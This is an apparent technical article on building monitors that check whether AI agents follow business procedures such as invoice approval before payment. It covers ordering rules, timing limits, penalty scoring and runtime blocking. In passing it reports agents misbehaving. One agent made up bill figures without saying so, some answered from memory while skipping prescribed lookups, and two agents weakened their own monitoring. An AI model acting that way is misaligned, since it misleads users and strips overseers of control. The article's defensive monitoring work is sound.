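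Other definitions have the same gap. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) links two tools when the output of one can serve as input to the other. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a dependency only if the later round would have been impossible or clearly wrong without the earlier one, judged against the final answer. In the pay-first run, the supplier gets the right sum with or without the approval, so the payment's dependency on it wouldn't count. These definitions suit training and testing agents, but anyone building an invoice monitor has to add the authorisations by hand.

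Doing steps in the wrong order sometimes also makes the final result wrong, which makes the mistake easier to catch. In a retail task in *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), the agent has to change the delivery address of a pending order before editing its items. An agent that edited the items first scored 0, while one that changed the address first scored 1.

Paying first leaves no such trace in the result, and neither does a change that is later undone. Suppose an agent enters a new account number in a supplier's file, then checks it, finds it wrong and restores the old one. The file ends up as it began, but another run could have paid the wrong account in the meantime. The length of the gap matters here, since two seconds of exposure are much less dangerous than a weekend. It hardly matters when the agent pays first, because the payment has already gone.

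### From the test to a list of rules

Applying the test to every pair of steps produces a partial order, in which some pairs have a required order and the rest can go in either order. The invoice procedure has six steps, which make 15 pairs. Of these, 14 have a required order, and only M and B can go in either order.

Only six of the 14 rules need to be written: R before M, R before B, M before A, B before A, A before P, and P before L. These imply the other eight. For example, if B comes before A and A comes before P, then B comes before P.

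This shortcut fails when a step can be missing. Suppose the company exempts small invoices from approval and switches off the three rules that mention A. The remaining rules allow 20 orders of the other five steps. In 18 of them, payment comes before both checks are complete, and in eight of those 18 it comes before the agent has opened the invoice. Adding "M before P" and "B before P" as explicit rules brings the number of allowed orders back to two. It seems safer to write out every rule that protects the payment, even when other rules imply it.

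The number of accepted orders is a useful measure of a partial order's tolerance. The full invoice procedure has six steps and accepts two of their 720 possible orders. With five independent checks between R and A, it would accept 120. If a builder expects two accepted orders but counts 30, a rule is probably missing.

Counting the valid orders is slow for large procedures because the general problem is #P-complete, meaning no known method solves it in polynomial time. But a monitor can check a run without the count by tracking which steps have had all their prerequisites completed, as a Petri net does with its tokens.

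### Learning the order from successful runs

A program can also estimate a partial order from past runs. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that set up cloud computing services. Different language models did the same task in different orders. In one example, some created a network switch before a security group and others did the reverse, so neither step seems to depend on the other. All of them started the servers after both steps.

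The method needs runs in which the order of steps varies. Li and colleagues compared the inferred rules with the true ones using F1. Over six cloud tasks, F1 was only 0.41 when 80% of the truly independent pairs of steps appeared in both orders somewhere in the records, but 0.87 when 90% did. The invoice procedure has just one independent pair. If the agent has always matched the purchase order before checking the bank details, the program has no evidence that the reverse is acceptable.

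Li and colleagues use the inferred order to run tasks automatically, so a missing ordering rule can crash the work, while an unnecessary one only slows it. They therefore suggest keeping any rule with a probability of at least one third. On a genetics workflow with 41 tasks, their program found 44 of 48 true dependencies and added 20 unnecessary ones.

Each unnecessary rule in a monitor can cause false alarms. Even when every independent pair had been seen in both orders, the rules inferred for the cloud tasks rejected about 15% of the successful runs. One remedy is to treat only the most probable rules as binding and the others as advice, as Li and colleagues do when they turn the inferred order into a procedure.

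The program learns only from successful runs, which is a bigger problem for payments. In the cloud, an agent that starts a server before its network exists gets an error, so that order never appears among the successful runs. But an agent that pays before approval gets no error, so a few such runs could lead the program to treat A and P as independent. Camargo and colleagues' rule for parallel steps has the same weakness. Cloud architects wrote the correct orders for Li and colleagues' tests, and an invoice monitor needs someone with the same authority to confirm which steps can change order.

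### When the true order is unknown

Agents often send several tool calls at once, and the trace may not show which came first. Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster (2025), in *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings*, say that one event precedes another only if it ended before the other started. If the order match runs from second 0 to second 4 and the bank check from second 2 to second 5, neither precedes the other, which is acceptable for these two steps.

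For A and P, even an overlap is a breach. If the agent sends the approval request and the payment in the same batch, it decided to pay before it could have seen the manager's answer, regardless of which call finished first.

Equal timestamps are harder to interpret, because the steps may have happened in the right order but the system recorded only the minute. Van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich (2020), in *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking*, also blame clocks that disagree and staff who enter their work at the end of a shift. In three real sets of records, 6%, 38% and 93% of runs contained events with the same timestamp. Sorting such events into a single sequence gives them an arbitrary order. According to *eST² Miner* (2025), a program that learns from records sorted by timestamp may therefore infer dependencies that are purely accidental.

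Process mining has several ways to handle uncertainty about the order of steps. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (Felli, Gianola and colleagues, 2022) searches for the possible order with the lowest total cost. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) records each uncertain time as a range and calculates the lowest and highest alignment cost over the orders the ranges allow. Van der Aa and colleagues give each order a probability based on other runs and take a weighted average. Their most accurate version uses how often one step directly follows another in runs where the order is certain.

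The table compares these methods on two invoice runs, counting each mismatch as 1. The last row assumes that approval came first in 99% of comparable past runs.

| Method | Cost if M and B share a timestamp | Cost if A and P share a timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-cost order | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest and highest cost | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2 |
| All orders equally likely | 0 | 1 |
| Orders weighted by past runs | 0 | 0.02 |

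The range is the most informative result for a monitor because it shows that the uncertainty about A and P matters, unlike that about M and B. A monitor that used the lowest-cost order would pass every pay-first run with equal timestamps.

Weighting by past runs works well for estimating how often a company follows its procedure. On 500 generated processes, van der Aa and colleagues got a typical error of 0.032 in a run's fitness, against 0.078 when they treated all orders as equally likely. The same weighting is a poor way to judge one payment, because the 99 runs that waited for approval would make the one that didn't wait look almost perfect.

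Using the highest cost seems right for mandatory rules. But if most runs have equal timestamps, this will raise an alarm on most runs, and the company should improve the record instead. For example, the approval system could issue a reference number that the agent must include in the payment call. A genuine number for the same invoice shows that the approval came first, regardless of the timestamps.

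When many events have no known order, listing every possible sequence takes too long. One run in van der Aa and colleagues' data had 4,608 possible orders. Siddiqui and colleagues instead align the partially ordered trace directly with the Petri net. Their method was faster than an earlier one when many steps ran in parallel but slower when few did, so the invoice procedure would gain little from it.

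### Correct answers in the wrong order

*AgentLTL*, published in July 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents break rules about order. It contains 12 templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, processes each with one of two tools depending on whether it is odd or even, and combines the results. The eight tools do simple arithmetic, and most have names such as tool_a, which give no hint of the right order. For each task, a program works out one correct run and derives the rules from it.

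The rules come in six layers. They check that the agent took the right branch, used the arguments given in the prompt, made the calls in the full expected sequence, kept particular pairs of calls in order, made the right number of calls, and used exactly the right arguments, including values it calculated during the task. The table shows the percentage of checks that seven models passed in each layer and the percentage of tasks they answered correctly.

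| Model | Branch | Prompt arguments | Full sequence | Pair order | Number of calls | Exact arguments | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 100 | 62 | 76 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86 | 99 | 69 | 81 | 89 | 94 | 43 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99 | 99 | 45 | 60 | 93 | 96 | 83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 99 | 29 | 49 | 94 | 95 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95 | 98 | 15 | 31 | 95 | 96 | 94 |
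| Gemma-4-26B | 87 | 94 | 11 | 14 | 87 | 83 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 74 | 12 | 25 | 86 | 68 | 56 |

Every model did worst on the layer that checks the full sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of these checks but answered 94% of the tasks correctly, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the sequence most often but answered fewer than half of the tasks correctly.

The rules may have been too strict. In the list task, the numbers don't depend on each other, so an agent could process the fourth before the first and still get the right total. A rule copied from one correct run would reject that order, just as the single list R M B A P L rejects the harmless swap. The sequence check also fails a whole run for a single misplaced call, although a run can have up to 50 calls. The published rates fit one check per run, which means DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed in 55 of 360 runs.

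DeepSeek-V4-Pro's other scores support this explanation. It passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls and 96% of those on exact arguments, which would be difficult for an agent that skipped much of the work. Its 31% on pair order is below the roughly 50% that random shuffling might give, probably because it sent many calls together. If two calls in the same batch count as having no order, every order check on that pair fails.

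*AgentLTL* favours a less charitable explanation, that models fall back on memory when following the procedure becomes demanding. It mentions skipped lookups and calls that a model sent in parallel when it should have made them one after another. If one call in a batch needed another's result, the agent must have guessed that result or worked it out without the tool.

The evidence for memory comes mainly from a separate experiment, in which three models answered 160 questions about where 16 software projects define particular functions and classes. Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, but in none of those runs had it read source code that supported everything named in its answer. Shortcuts of that kind are real, but they involve missing steps and don't explain a changed order. *AgentLTL* also cites differences between well-known and little-known projects as a sign that the models were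 remembering. Yet its detailed results show 52% correct answers for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular, the reverse of what memory would predict. (The popular projects may also be larger and harder to search.)

Overly strict rules therefore seem the better explanation for most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures, though not for those of Gemma-4-26B, which got two thirds of its answers wrong. Researchers could test this by rescoring the same runs with rules that require an order only where one call uses another's result. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro then passed nearly every check, the original rules were too strict. A second experiment could change what a tool returns without changing its name or description. An agent that uses the tool's results would give the new correct answer, while one that guesses them would probably give the old one.

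Neither experiment would show how often agents pay before getting approval. The benchmark's tools only calculate, so no call authorises another and stopping halfway does no damage. A swap can therefore fail the test there only because one call uses another's result. To measure the more dangerous mistakes, a benchmark would need tools that change something, such as a simulated bank that makes payments whether or not a manager has approved them.

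## Judging runs that are faster or shorter than expected

A monitor that checks only the steps and their order can't catch a run in which the approval came two seconds after the request. But agents are often fast for good reasons, so the monitor also has to find out which steps took less time than expected and whether anyone needed that time.

### Same steps, parallel steps or fewer steps

| Why the run is short | Example | What to check before accepting it |
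|---|---|---|
| The same steps, done faster | The order match takes 3 seconds instead of 40 | The call succeeded, its result concerns this invoice, and no rule sets a minimum time |
| Steps done in parallel | The order match and the bank check run together | Neither step needs the other, and the payment started only after the approval arrived |
| Fewer steps | The bank check is missing | The procedure allows the omission for this invoice |

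The monitor can't tell from the total time whether the agent ran two steps at once or skipped one. If the order match takes 40 seconds and the bank check takes 30, running them together saves 30 seconds, and so does skipping the bank check. The monitor has to time each step and each gap between steps.

Some systems save time by guessing the agent's next tool call from past calls and running it before the model has finished writing the real one. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this with streams of 400 calls, a little under half of them to tools with irreversible effects, such as moving money. Each guess copied the user's last call to the same tool, so a guessed payment could go to the last supplier the company paid. Running every guess caused 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Running irreversible guesses only when they closely matched the request still caused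 40. Holding all irreversible calls until the model had confirmed them caused none, but delayed about 41 correct ones.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a similar rule. A step may start early if it has no side effects, if a corrected second attempt overwrites the first, or if the system can hold back its effect. Charging a card meets none of these conditions. The invoice agent may therefore draft a payment while it waits for the manager, but it mustn't send one.

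Fewer tool calls don't always mean a missing step. An agent may have stopped repeating lookups, and agents trained with *AgentLTL*'s reward also made fewer calls. CORE's efficiency score can't show whether a step is missing, because it is undefined for a run shorter than any accepted path. The monitor has to look for the evidence behind the result, as it does when an agent answers without the prescribed tools. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that couldn't read images of bills, made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

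### When the time itself is a safeguard

A clerk might need four minutes to match an invoice to an order because the two records are in different programs. Nothing depends on the work taking that long, so a monitor doesn't need to set a minimum time for an agent that does it in three seconds.

In other cases, the delay is itself a control. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* describes a rule under which banks hold certain digital transfers for 24 hours or reject them. According to Malay Mail (2025), the rule applies when more than half the balance of an account with at least S$50,000 would leave within 24 hours. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* explains that a delay gives customers time to cancel an unauthorised transfer. A company could similarly require a day between a change to a supplier's bank details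 and the first payment to the new account, so that someone can phone the supplier to check. An agent that pays three seconds after the change has bypassed the control, even if the new account turns out to be genuine.

Process mining already has a rule for minimum waits. *Efficient Checking of Temporal Compliance Rules Over Business Process Event Logs* (2021) includes a pattern in which event B must follow event A after at least a given time. The choice of A matters because, if a 24-hour wait before payment starts when the agent opens the invoice, the agent could change the bank details after 23 hours and pay an hour later.

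The payment system should enforce the wait, because agents are poor judges of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model receives text and has no direct sense of how long anything took. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would recheck information after a delay when people thought they should. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Newer models may do better, but a clock in the payment system is simple and doesn't depend on the model.

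### How long people take to approve

An approval needs a minimum time if its purpose is to have a person read the invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw rows. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

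| What the reviewer saw | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact tool call as well | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

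Slower decisions were mostly better, but the slower interfaces also gave people more information, so the extra time may not be the reason. The slowest interface wasn't the best, although the difference between the two slowest could be due to chance. Even with the shortest prompt, the median decision took eight times as long as the approval in the fast run.

Very quick approvals may come from habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session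 to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers weren't risking their own work, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where users of ordinary approval prompts stopped 60% of the overreaching actions they saw.

A long gap between a request and its approval doesn't show that anyone read the request, either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their first and last tenth of reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the code mostly sat in a queue, though they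 can't rule out that the code also improved and needed fewer comments.

An invoice could likewise wait six hours before a manager approves it in two seconds. The approval system should record when the manager opens the invoice and measure the minimum review time from then. A manager could still leave the window open and do something else. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work just to score well on the measure. They also suggest planting known errors, which tests whether managers notice a bad invoice rather than how long they look at it.

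A forced pause may help a little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions with advice from a simulated AI. When they reported high trust in the AI, a ten-second wait before their final answer reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

For the fast run, the monitor should first check where the approval came from. If it came from an automatic rule for small sums, the monitor only has to confirm that the amount was under the limit. If it came from a manager, it was too fast to count as a review, so the system should hold the payment and ask the manager again. If the agent approved its own request, it breached the procedure, however long the approval took.

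### Learning a normal range

A monitor can also learn usual times from past runs. Stertz, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma (2020), in *Temporal Conformance Checking at Runtime based on Time-infused Process Models*, add a temporal profile to a process model. The profile holds the mean and standard deviation of each step's duration and of each gap between steps. For a new time x, the program calculates

z = |x − mean| / standard deviation

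and reports a deviation if z exceeds a limit, which can differ from step to step.

Suppose managers take an average of 30 minutes to approve an invoice and the limit is two standard deviations. The result for a two-second approval depends on the spread:

| Standard deviation | Lower limit | z for two seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.0 | Alarm |
| 40 minutes | −50 minutes | 0.75 | No alarm |

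An approval can't take less than zero minutes, so with the larger standard deviation the monitor can never flag a fast one. In general, it can flag a fast run only if the standard deviation is smaller than the mean divided by the limit. With a limit of three, it can't flag a fast approval even in the first row, because an approval that took zero minutes would be exactly three standard deviations below the mean.

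The time office work takes normally varies widely. Most managers might answer within half an hour while a few answer after the weekend, and those few long waits widen the band of expected times on both sides.

### A test on loans and factory robots

Stertz and colleagues tested their method on 13,087 loan applications. They built the profile from the first 80% and replayed the rest as a live stream, with a limit of three. The program flagged 43 of 12,650 durations and 259 of 12,654 gaps. In one case, a fraud check that took 74 seconds on average ran from nine in the morning until a quarter past six the next day.

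All of those alarms must have been for slowness, because the lower limit is below zero for all 18 measures in the published profile (six durations and twelve gaps). The program could not have flagged a rushed fraud check, which may be more dangerous than a slow one. Nobody who knew the lender's work judged the alarms, so the test doesn't show how many mattered.

The second test used a factory where a robot removes and measures metal parts. The robot takes 23.2 seconds on average to extract a part, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the lower limit is 18.9 seconds. Ten of the twelve published robot steps have a positive lower limit. In each of the other two, at least one very long run had widened the band. Fast steps matter in this factory because a broken cutting tool no longer touches the metal, so the machining finishes early. The program flagged 27 of 1,373 durations and 47 of 1,334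 gaps, and an expert assessed the results and found them useful. Stertz and colleagues didn't measure how many real faults the program missed.

They also turn time into a penalty by multiplying z by a weight and adding the result to the alignment cost. This can badly distort the total. The overnight fraud check took about 119 standard deviations longer than the mean, so with a weight of 1 it would add as much as 119 missing steps. A slow but harmless step could outweigh a missing approval that carries a penalty of 10. For controls, it seems better to keep the minimum time as a mandatory rule outside the score.

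### Better limits for fast runs

Taking logarithms of the times fixes the negative limit. If approvals have a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 40, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the median is 18 minutes. The lower limit of the two-deviation band is then 2.4 minutes, and a two-second approval is about six deviations below the middle. (Zero has no logarithm, so this needs timestamps finer than a minute.)

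Percentile limits don't require approval times to follow a bell curve. The monitor could flag any approval faster than 99% of past ones, but it would then keep flagging about one normal approval in a hundred. It would also need several hundred past approvals to set the limit. If 5% of those were careless two-second clicks, the limit would fall among them and most new careless clicks would not be flagged.

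Automatic approvals cause a similar problem for both methods. If an automatic rule granted half of all past approvals within two seconds, a manager's two-second approval will look normal too. The company should keep a separate profile for each kind of approver.

A fixed minimum time suits controls because it doesn't depend on how managers behaved in the past. If nobody could open and read an invoice in under ten seconds, a ten-second minimum catches any run that is too fast for the invoice to have been read. For steps that aren't controls, an unusually short time is only a reason to check that the work happened.

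PM4Py, an open-source process mining library, implements the method of Stertz and colleagues and has an option to count only business hours. This stops a weekend from making an approval look slow. However, a manager who spends ten minutes on an invoice on a Saturday would then seem to have approved it instantly, so checks for minimum times should count all hours.

### Why old timings stop working

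A company that replaces clerks with an agent may have years of timings, but only for the clerks, and the agent may work much faster. Wang and colleagues compared 48 human workers with four agent setups on 16 office tasks. The humans and agents shared 83% of their steps and did those steps in the same order 99.8% of the time. But on tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. If a clerk averages ten minutes for an order match, with a standard deviation of three minutes, an agent that saved the same share of time would need about 70 seconds. That is 2.9 standard deviations below the clerk's mean, so a band of two standard deviations would flag nearly every good run.

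Timings from one agent may not apply to another either, and they can change even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. In Song and colleagues' tests, drafting tool calls from past ones let a model write the same calls up to 1.74 times as fast. At that speed, a model that had averaged 60 seconds on a step, with a standard deviation of five, would take about 34 seconds, five standard deviations below the old mean.

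When the model or the system that runs it changes, the company should rerun a set of known invoices and build a new profile of the agent's own steps. It shouldn't lower the minimum time for approvals, because a new model doesn't make the manager read faster.

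## Fixed limits, graded penalties and what the monitor does next

A company that has given each kind of deviation a weight can add up the weights for a run, but it still has to decide how the monitor should respond to the total, such as by raising an alarm, subtracting points or blocking the next payment. The total also doesn't show how serious any single deviation was, because a handful of trivial slips can add up to as much as an unapproved payment.

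### Three ways to use the total

Suppose a run contains n₁ deviations of one kind, each with weight w₁, n₂ of another kind with weight w₂, and so on. Its weighted distance is

d = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

A monitor can use d in three common ways:

- Fixed limit: raise an alarm if d > t
- Proportional penalty: penalty = k × d
- Penalty on the excess: penalty = k × max(0, d − t)

Here, t is the edge of the tolerance band, and k sets how steeply the penalty rises. The table uses t = 4 and k = 1, with a weight of 5 for a missing approval and 1 for an unnecessary lookup.

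| What went wrong | d | Fixed limit | Proportional penalty | Penalty on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unnecessary lookup | 1 | No alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Four unnecessary lookups | 4 | No alarm | 4 | 0 |
| Five unnecessary lookups | 5 | Alarm | 5 | 1 |
| Missing approval | 5 | Alarm | 5 | 1 |
| Twenty unnecessary lookups | 20 | Alarm | 20 | 16 |

With a fixed limit, the monitor's verdict changes at the fifth lookup, and the next fifteen have no further effect. This suits a decision with only two outcomes, such as whether to block a payment. The two penalties change gradually, so they are better for ranking runs or training an agent, but someone still has to decide how large a penalty should trigger action.

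A monitor with a tolerance band does not respond to deviations inside the band. If 1,000 runs each lack a log entry (weight 1), the fixed limit raises no alarms and the penalties on the excess add up to zero, even though 1,000 entries are missing from the ledger. The proportional penalties add up to 1,000. A monitor with a band therefore also needs to count each kind of deviation across all runs. The proportional penalty has the opposite weakness, since it treats twenty harmless lookups as four times as bad as one unapproved payment.

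If the company raises t to 5 to stop the alarms about five lookups, a missing approval passes as well. It can avoid this by giving each kind of deviation its own band:

penalty = w₁ × max(0, n₁ − t₁) + w₂ × max(0, n₂ − t₂) + …

The company could allow three unnecessary lookups and no missing approvals. An agent that made no unnecessary lookups then couldn't use that allowance to offset a missing approval. But eight unnecessary lookups would still get the same penalty as one missing approval.

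### What a sum can't express

*AgentLTL* uses a weighted sum of rules instead of deviations. Its compliance score is

1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Suppose the invoice procedure has an approval rule with a weight of 5 and fifteen trivial rules with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 20. An agent that skips the approval scores 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. An agent that gets the approval but breaks five trivial rules, for instance by leaving out a reference number or using the wrong date format, also scores 0.75, so no threshold on this score can separate the two runs.

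Adding rules dilutes this score, just as adding steps dilutes a distance. With twenty more trivial rules, a trace that skips the approval scores 0.875. Because each rule either holds or fails, a trace that covers 50 payments gets the same score whether one payment lacked approval or all 50 did.

A sum can give the approval rule absolute priority only if that rule's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the trivial rules, and someone has to check both the weights and the threshold whenever the list changes. With the approval rule's weight raised to 16, skipping the approval scores 1 − 16/31 = 0.48 and breaking all fifteen trivial rules scores 0.52, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If a colleague later adds two more trivial rules, skipping the approval scores 0.52 and no longer triggers the alarm.

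It is simpler to take the approval out of the sum. The monitor can then work in two steps:

1. Check the mandatory rules. If the run breaks one, act on that breach, whatever the rest of the run looks like.
2. If it breaks none, add up the penalties for the other deviations and compare the total with t.

For the invoice runs, suppose a missing log entry and each unnecessary lookup after the third have a weight of 1 each, and t is 4. The mandatory rules require approval and a bank check before payment, and at least ten seconds for a manager's review.

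| Run | Mandatory rule broken | Graded penalty | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | None | 0 | Nothing |
| Pay first | Approval before payment | Not needed | Immediate alarm |
| No approval | Approval before payment | Not needed | Immediate alarm |
| No log | None | 1 | A clerk adds the entry |
| Fast run, approved by a manager | Minimum review time | Not needed | The manager reviews the invoice again |
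| No log and eight unnecessary lookups | None | 6 | Ordinary alarm |

The drawback of a mandatory rule is that bad records cause false alarms. When a manager gives approval by telephone, for example, the monitor will raise an alarm until someone enters the approval in the system. The list of mandatory rules should therefore be short and use the company's most reliable records. It should include a ban on changing the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and a graded score might count such a change as just one extra step.

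### Ranking runs without weights

Hallé, in *A Tree-Based Definition of Business Process Conformance*, objects to scores for a related reason. A score puts all runs on one scale, so any two runs must either tie or rank one above the other, even if they broke unrelated rules. People may also read too much into the numbers, for example by treating a run that scores 1/4 as half as compliant as one that scores 1/2.

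Hallé's alternative compares two runs directly. A program splits a condition into its parts and records which parts held in each run. Take the condition that the agent must match the order, check the bank details and get approval before it pays:

| Run | Order match | Bank check | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| No bank check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | No | No |

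When two runs both break the condition, one ranks below the other if it has every failure the other has, plus at least one more. The run with neither check ranks below the other two. The run with no approval and the run with no bank check are incomparable, meaning neither ranks above the other.

When both runs satisfy a condition, the program compares which parts of the condition each run met. If either of two managers may approve an invoice, a run in which both approved ranks above a run in which only one did. A run that satisfies the condition never ranks below one that breaks it.

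Amounts need a series of bands. The condition could require the payment to be within $0, within $10 and within $100 of the approved amount. A $50 overpayment fails the first two parts and a $5 overpayment fails only the first, so the $50 error ranks lower. Errors of $5 and $8 rank equally because both fail only the first part.

This method treats the unapproved payment and the run with five trivial breaches, which both scored 0.75, as incomparable. That is more accurate than calling them equal, but the company thinks the unapproved payment is worse, and the method can't express this without extra information. It also provides no threshold. It seems most useful after the monitor has applied the mandatory rules, for deciding which of several runs that broke the same rule to look at first.

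Speed may be a problem. Hallé found that comparing two runs of an online shop took two to three milliseconds on average. But in one test on a bank's procedure, 33 of 45 comparisons exceeded the three-second limit, although the runs had only 13 to 21 events. That test used a rule that staff must obtain and verify a customer's information before they open an account, which closely resembles approval before payment. The program has to pair up the failures in the two runs, and the number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of failures. Standard matching algorithms can find a pairing without trying them all, so faster software might remove much of the delay.

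### Judging a run before it ends

A monitor meant to prevent an unapproved payment has to act during the run when a violation is permanent and wait when it is temporary. *AgentLTL* makes the same distinction and treats a violation as certain once no later step can repair it.

| Rule | When a breach becomes certain |
|---|---|
| Approval comes before payment | When the agent pays without approval |
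| The agent pays at most once | At the second payment |
| A log entry follows the payment | Only when the run ends without one |
| A log entry follows within three steps of the payment | After the third step |

The last two rows show that adding a deadline to a rule lets the monitor check it during the run instead of only at the end. "Certain" refers only to the trace, since the company may still recover a duplicate payment.

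To prevent a breach, the monitor has to check each tool call before the tool runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the longer trace definitely breaks a rule. It would block both the pay-first and no-approval runs when the agent proposes the payment.

Distance scores need a similar adjustment. An ordinary alignment compares the trace with a complete run, so it counts every step the agent hasn't reached yet as missing. Raun and Awad (2022) explain in *I Will Survive* that a prefix-alignment avoids this by comparing the trace with the beginning of an allowed run. The table shows both scores as the no-approval run unfolds, with each mismatch adding 1.

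| Steps so far | Cost of an ordinary alignment | Cost of a prefix-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 0 |
| R M | 4 | 0 |
| R M B | 3 | 0 |
| R M B P | 2 | 1 |
| R M B P L | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary cost is highest when the agent has done nothing wrong and falls to its lowest value after the unapproved payment. The prefix cost rises only when the agent pays. It can never fall as the trace grows, because any explanation of the longer trace contains an explanation of the shorter one whose cost is no higher. A monitor that raises an alarm when the lowest prefix cost passes t will therefore never have to withdraw the alarm because of the agent's later actions.

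If only a missing approval carries a penalty of 10, the loophole that spared the pay-first run the higher penalty also applies to the no-approval run. After R M B P, an ordinary alignment would give a total penalty of 11, but the prefix-alignment with the lowest penalty treats the payment as an extra step, for a total of 1, because the approval might still come. The high penalty therefore has no effect when the monitor could stop the payment. As before, a mandatory rule or a high penalty for an extra payment fixes this.

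Finding the best prefix-alignment can take too long for a live monitor when a procedure is large. Raun and Awad speed up the search by storing a sample of the allowed runs in a tree, where runs that start the same way share a branch. In extreme cases their program was about a thousand times as fast as the leading method, but it doesn't always find the best prefix-alignment, so it could occasionally raise an alarm that an exact search wouldn't. The invoice procedure doesn't need this shortcut because it allows its steps in only two orders.

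### Warning the agent or stopping the run

When a proposed call breaks a rule, the monitor can respond in several ways. *AgentLTL* defines four:

- Tolerate: record a warning and let the call run.
- Block and warn: refuse the call and tell the agent why. If the agent's very next call is identical, treat it as deliberate and let it run.
- Soft block: refuse the call and explain, but end the run after repeated breaches.
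- Hard stop: refuse the call and end the run at once.

Its main experiment compared no intervention, soft block, and block and warn on its benchmark of arithmetic procedures. Each of seven models made 360 runs in each setting. The soft block ended a run after three breaches of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, block and warn | Compliance, soft block | Correct, no intervention | Correct, block and warn | Correct, soft block |
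|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |

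Block and warn raised compliance in five of the seven models. It raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average, but all of that gain came from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than they did without intervention.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94% correct to 71%. Many of the benchmark's rules about order were probably stricter than the tasks required, so the monitor may have blocked calls that did no harm. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time in a review of finished runs, but during a live run it can ruin work that would otherwise have been correct. It therefore seems sensible to block calls only for mandatory rules and to record other deviations without interrupting.

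The soft block did worse overall. The text of *AgentLTL* calls it the worst setting for four of the seven models, but the published scores put the number at three by compliance and five by correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the clearest drop, from 79% of tasks answered correctly when it could recover from a warning to 33% when repeated breaches ended the run.

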